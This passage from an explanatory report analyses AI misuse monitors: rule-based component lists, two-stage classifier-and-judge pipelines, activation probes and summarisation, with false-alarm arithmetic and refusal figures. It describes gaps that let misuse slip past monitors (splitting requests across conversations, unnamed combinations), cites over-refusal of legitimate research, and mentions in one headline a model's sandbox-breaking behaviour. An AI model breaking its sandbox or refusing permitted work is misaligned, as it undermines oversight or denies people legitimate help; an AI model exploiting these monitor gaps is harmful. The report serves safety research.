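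Better detectors wouldn't prevent these false alarms, because all three components really are present. The problem is the rule that flags any conversation containing them. A developer can add a fourth component, but its value depends on how rare it is among harmless conversations that already contain the other three. "Laboratory equipment" is rare in ordinary chat but would hardly reduce the number of biologists flagged. "Wanting to hurt people" might appear in only one in 100 of the flagged harmless conversations, which would cut 12,500 false alarms to 125. But most people planning harm don't announce it. If 30% of the dangerous conversations express that wish clearly enough to detect, recall falls from 86% to 26%.

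Rules can recover some recall by accepting alternatives, as GAVEL's romance rule does with its instructions and means of payment, but each alternative adds its own false alarms. If eight detectors each fire wrongly in 1% of conversations, and their errors are independent, at least one will fire wrongly in about 8%.

The length of conversation that a rule covers has a similar effect. GAVEL's list normally covers the whole conversation, which in the test meant up to 18 exchanges. Suppose each of two detectors independently fires wrongly in 1% of exchanges. Over 18 exchanges, each has a 17% chance of firing wrongly at least once, and the chance that both do is 2.7%. If the rule required both to fire in the same exchange, the chance would be 0.18%. But that rule would miss the tax scammer who mentions the bill first and the arrest six messages later.

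### Combinations that nobody wrote down

A developer can write rules only for combinations that someone has recognised as dangerous. GAVEL's 23 elements form 253 pairs and 1,771 triples, and its nine rules cover few of them. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can know every harmful intention in advance, so any written set of rules is incomplete.

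Cybersecurity teams have had this problem for years. *APT-MCL* (2026), a paper on detecting long-running attacks on computer networks, notes that systems built from reports of past attacks struggle with threats missing from those reports. The rules also take a lot of expert knowledge to write, and they go out of date as attackers change their methods. GAVEL's approach comes from this field, so we should expect it to have the same weakness.

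The monitor could instead flag any combination of components that rarely occurs in ordinary use. But almost every combination is rare, and most new ones will be harmless.

For mirror life, a rule that required bacteria, immunity and ecology would also have flagged a lecture on wildlife diseases. A more precise rule would have needed a detector for mirror-image molecules, which are not a common component. New dangers will often combine one new part with several old ones, as in the rule for covert medical promotion.

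Components do make it easier to find missed cases later. If the developer has kept the list of components for each past conversation, they can quickly check all of those lists against a new rule. To use a probe trained later, they would need either the stored activations, which take up far more space, or to run the model on every conversation again.

### Relations between the parts

A list of components shows that "taxation" and "threaten" both appeared, but not whether they were related. This is the binding problem again, and it gets worse when a rule covers a whole conversation. For example, someone might ask for help with a tax form and, ten messages later, for a villain's speech in a short story. If the speech includes a threat, the tax-scam rule fires even though the two requests are unrelated.

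A monitor also needs to track who does what to whom. A frightened person might write that a caller from the tax office threatened them with arrest and ask whether this is a scam. The conversation is about taxes and threats, but the user is the victim. GAVEL partly avoids this confusion by building roles into its elements. "Threaten" means the model makes a threat, not that threats are the topic, and "send" means the model tells the user to send something. One idea may then need separate elements for making a threat, reporting one, and asking how to respond to one, each with its own training texts.

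"And" and "or" together can express some relations that no linear probe can. Olah's selection of black circles and white triangles can be written as "(black and circle) or (white and triangle)", provided only one shape is in view. But someone has to write out every acceptable pairing, and many relations have too many pairings to list.

The compliance test by Sadhu and colleagues includes maximum and minimum times for keeping data, so a system has to compare the storage time with the number in the rule. A developer could write "(maximum rule and long storage) or (minimum rule and short storage)", but a detector couldn't learn "long storage" once and use it everywhere, because whether 90 days is long depends on the rule. In that test, only the language model that reasoned step by step did well, and such reasoning is slower and more expensive than checking a list.

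A weapons monitor has the same problem when the danger lies in a quantity or a sequence. A safe procedure and an unsafe one can use the same materials and steps and differ only in the amounts or the order, so a list of components would be identical for both.

### Parts in separate conversations

GAVEL starts a new list for each conversation. If a user discusses pathogens, production and concealment in three separate conversations, no list contains all three.

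A monitor could fix this by keeping one list for each user, but an "and" rule over such a list would soon fire on nearly everyone. Suppose again that each of the three components appears independently in 5% of harmless conversations. After 20 conversations, a user has a 64% chance of having mentioned any given component and a 26% chance of having mentioned all three. After 100, the chance of having mentioned all three is 98%. Limiting the list to the past week would reduce false alarms but miss any project that takes longer, as making a weapon presumably would.

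Some harms have no suspicious parts. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each request looks the same in both cases, and only the pattern across many requests reveals the fraud.

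They solved this by having a language model summarise each interaction in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing particular interactions for a human reviewer to check. Unlike a list of components, a summary can record which components belong together. They also instructed the model to flag obvious harms missing from its list of known harms, and in one case it flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

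Anthropic staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Those summaries covered people and test teams using Claude to operate a computer, and the worst real misuse found was advertising spam. A slow scientific project would be harder to summarise because its dangerous part might be one technical choice in a long, otherwise ordinary discussion, which a summary of a few hundred tokens could easily leave out.

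## Can one monitor use both levels?

A list of components flags too many biologists, and a probe for the rare concept may have too few training examples. A developer can also use the two levels in sequence. The first stage uses little compute and checks every conversation for something broad, such as whether it is about biology. The second stage, usually a language model that reads the text, checks the flagged conversations for the rare danger. This stage is slower and uses more compute, but it runs on only a small share of the traffic. The developer can therefore use a model that identifies who is doing what to whom, which a list of components can't record.

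### What the second stage can't recover

In the earlier example, a monitor screened a billion conversations, caught 950 of the 1,000 dangerous ones, and raised about a million false alarms. Suppose a second stage rechecks everything the monitor flagged, and flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 855 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, reducing the false alarms for each dangerous conversation from about 1,000 to about 12. A reviewer who can check 50 alarms a day would need about 217 days to check them all, instead of about 20,000.

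Recall falls from 95% to 86%, because 145 dangerous conversations now get through. The second stage wrongly cleared 95 of these, so a better second stage could catch them. The first stage missed the other 50 and never passed them on, so even a perfect second stage can't raise recall above the first stage's 95%.

This is a reason to make the first stage broad, but a broader first stage also flags more harmless conversations. The table compares the narrow first stage with a topic filter that catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and flags 5% of the harmless ones.

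| First stage: recall, harmless flagged | Second stage: dangerous confirmed, harmless confirmed | Final recall | False alarms per dangerous conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 0.1% | none | 95% | 1,000 |
| 95%, 0.1% | 90%, 1% | 86% | 10 |
| 99%, 5% | 90%, 1% | 89% | 500 |
| 99%, 5% | 90%, 0.02% | 89% | 10 |

The topic filter adds less than four points of recall, and the second stage must be 50 times as selective to keep false alarms at 10.

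The 1% figure is also optimistic with the narrow first stage. That stage has already filtered out the easy cases, so many of the harmless conversations it passes on are near misses. If half of the million are near misses, and the second stage confirms 10% of those and 1% of the rest, there are 55 false alarms for each dangerous conversation instead of 10. A developer therefore has to measure the second stage on the conversations the first stage sends it, not on ordinary traffic.

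### A topic filter followed by a judge

OpenAI has used this design for biology since at least July 2025, when it published figures for both stages in *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety documentation for a model that could browse the web and use a computer. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model checks whether the response fits one of three main categories: help with weapons that has hardly any legitimate use, practical help that could serve either research or an attack, and general scientific explanation. The system covers the user's messages, the model's use of tools and its final answer.

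OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. On a sample resembling real traffic, the classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was biology. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous or high-risk cases in a deliberately difficult test, and 64.7% of its alarms were correct.

Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but this doesn't estimate the share of real dangers the system catches, because the difficult test included dangerous cases that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and the topic classifier's 96% covers biology of every kind. A detailed request about growing a pathogen is probably easier to recognise as biology than text that mentions biology only in passing.

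The 64.7% doesn't apply to real traffic either. If the difficult test contained equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, the monitor flagged 46% of the harmless ones. Most harmless biology requests are much easier to classify than those, but dangerous requests are far rarer in real traffic than in tests, so the share of alarms that are correct could be much lower.

The broad second category can cover new dangers without naming them. It includes practical help with designing, modifying or spreading any self-replicating biological agent, so it would cover mirror bacteria. The monitor would still have to detect that an answer helps with such a project, and Esvelt's study suggests that a model may miss the danger.

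OpenAI still used two stages when it released a much stronger model in September 2026, and it also applied them to chemistry and cybersecurity (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The first stage now combines topic classifiers that read the model's activations with an updated version of the older kind of classifier, and it escalates a conversation if any of them fires. This raises the maximum recall the system can reach. If two classifiers each miss 5% of the relevant conversations independently, only 0.25% escape both. Together they also produce more false alarms, but at this stage a false alarm only takes up some of the second stage's time.

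For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while the model is writing it. A separate check then determines whether the answer is blocked or continues.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the safeguards on requests that it thought a model should refuse and on harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they measure the whole system rather than the monitor alone.

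OpenAI argues that the system need not catch every request, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives a monitor several chances. In the running example, a second stage that independently misses 10% of the requests it receives would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But the first stage's mistakes may not be independent. If it misses 5% of attackers because of their subject or language, it may miss the same people every time. Recall over a whole project would then rise from 86% towards a limit of 95%.

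### Making the first stage almost free

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with two stages, both meant to detect harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even the first stage therefore targets the danger itself rather than a broad topic.

The cost of any two-stage system is easy to work out. If the first stage costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e, then

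average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In one design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of conversations. On average, the two stages together therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on every conversation. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so a more efficient second stage would have saved little.

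They then replaced the small model with a linear probe on the activations of the model they were protecting, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The protected model computes these activations anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. They estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. With c₁ near zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of its previous value.

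| Design | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The researchers compare the final system's 0.050% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for an earlier system in 2025. But the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, so the probe's main benefit was its lower computing cost. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, as we would expect from a probe that responds partly to a request's subject matter.

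The probe also improved the final decision. Its scores agreed less with those of a language-model classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other, so the probe and the classifier could correct some of each other's mistakes. For escalated conversations, the system therefore combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system blocks any answer whose final score is above zero, and the probe scores an answer at 4 while the classifier scores it at −1. The final score is 1.75, so the system blocks the answer. A rule that required both scores to be above zero would have allowed it. Averaging can block a conversation that the classifier alone would have cleared, but not one that the probe never escalated.

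In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, testers found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence about determined attackers, but it doesn't measure the system's recall in ordinary use. That would require searching for dangerous conversations among those the monitor didn't flag. In the running example, the first stage leaves 50 dangerous conversations among roughly 999 million, so a reviewer would have to read about 20 million to find one.

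If one conversation in a million is dangerous, refusing 0.05% of all conversations means about 500 refusals for each dangerous one. That would be impractical if a person had to read every case, but with a refusal the user loses only one answer. Banning someone requires better evidence. OpenAI looks at activity across an account before deciding whether to restrict or ban it, and sends some accounts to human reviewers.

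### What broad filters cost researchers

Some companies act directly on a broad first stage. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The blocked requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, so users still got an answer. Anthropic judged this better than delaying Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

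In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Students, doctors and patients asking about lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

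Its examples show that a finer filter is hard to build because legitimate research can share components with dangerous work. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on substances in snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Better component detectors wouldn't help, because the legitimate research does contain those components.

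The filters have changed with each release. Anthropic warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It later reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that cybersecurity false positives had fallen 60%, partly because the new model was now allowed to help users find software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them. Blocked requests can therefore fall because the rules changed as well as because the detector improved.

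Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). It still blocks most biology research tasks.

Average scores can hide this problem. On a test of scientific research tasks listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 74.6%, compared with 75.3% for a version with fewer safeguards. Most scientists would hardly notice the difference, but a virologist might lose access to the stronger model for nearly all their work.

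Safeguards can greatly limit a model's usefulness to specialists. Security teams, for example, often write a harmless demonstration of an attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards, compared with 92% with the settings for approved defenders.

### Checking the person as well as the text

Checking who is asking can separate a vaccine researcher from an attacker even when they type the same question.

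Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. OpenAI also runs access programmes for both fields. Its biology programme admits only organisations, after reviewing the institution and the intended work, while individual security specialists can apply to its cybersecurity programme.

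Verification could prevent most false alarms because nearly all of them involve biologists. Under the earlier rule with three components, biologists received about 10,240 of the 10,280 false alarms per million conversations. If verification exempted four-fifths of their conversations from that rule, about 2,090 false alarms would remain. Those still affected would probably include students and independent researchers.

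Verification also moves some of the risk to approved users, because someone can steal an approved account or an approved employee can use one for a different purpose. OpenAI therefore still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Under its settings for approved defenders, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of unrestricted cybersecurity requests. The second stage matters more than the first for these users because nearly everything they write is on a sensitive topic.

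### Searching for combinations nobody has named

Both stages look for dangers that someone has described, at least in broad terms. Searching past conversations with SAEs might help to find others. Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. To detect a known concept, a researcher can train a probe on the original activations, which contain more information than the SAE's version of them. But a probe can't list concepts that nobody thought to look for.

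One of their examples is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected the entries that best predicted engagement, and used a language model to describe what those entries responded to. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest get more engagement. They could then label headlines for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. An entry that fires on only half of the relevant headlines can still suggest the right hypothesis, but a monitor built on it would miss the other half.

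A developer could use the same method to study a monitor's mistakes. The running example produces about 10,000 false alarms after the second stage, which is plenty of data. The developer might find that many come from crossword clues or a particular video game, and could then add similar near misses to the training data.

Discovering a new danger is much harder because there are few cases to learn from. Suppose investigators know of three conversations about it, and each feature or combination of features appears in 1% of harmless conversations. The chance that a particular one appears in all three by luck is one in a million. With 10,000 features, probably no single feature will, but about 50 of the 50 million pairs and about 167,000 of the 167 billion triples will. Most real triples are rarer than 1%, but even at 0.1%, about 167 would appear in all three by luck.

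Peng and colleagues handle unreliable entries by checking each hypothesis on labelled data. This is easy for headlines, because there are thousands more to check. A developer with three known cases may not have a fourth to check against. If there are no known cases, the SAE entries have no outcome to predict, so the developer can only look for unusual combinations, nearly all of which will be harmless. The dictionary may also lack an entry for the one rare part that matters, such as mirror-image molecules.

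Experts could write imaginary dangerous conversations to provide more examples, but those would contain the combinations the experts had already thought of.

The records may not go back far enough either. Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. If it then deletes the ordinary ones, a search would find only the last 30 days of a project that takes months, and the user may have put the components together in the early conversations.

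Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem. There is a good case for that view for biological weapons at present, because the main threat in OpenAI's plans for its current models is a novice trying to obtain or make a known pathogen, which developers can describe and write examples of. Unnamed combinations matter more for the next level of risk OpenAI is preparing for, in which an expert tries to create a new pathogen.
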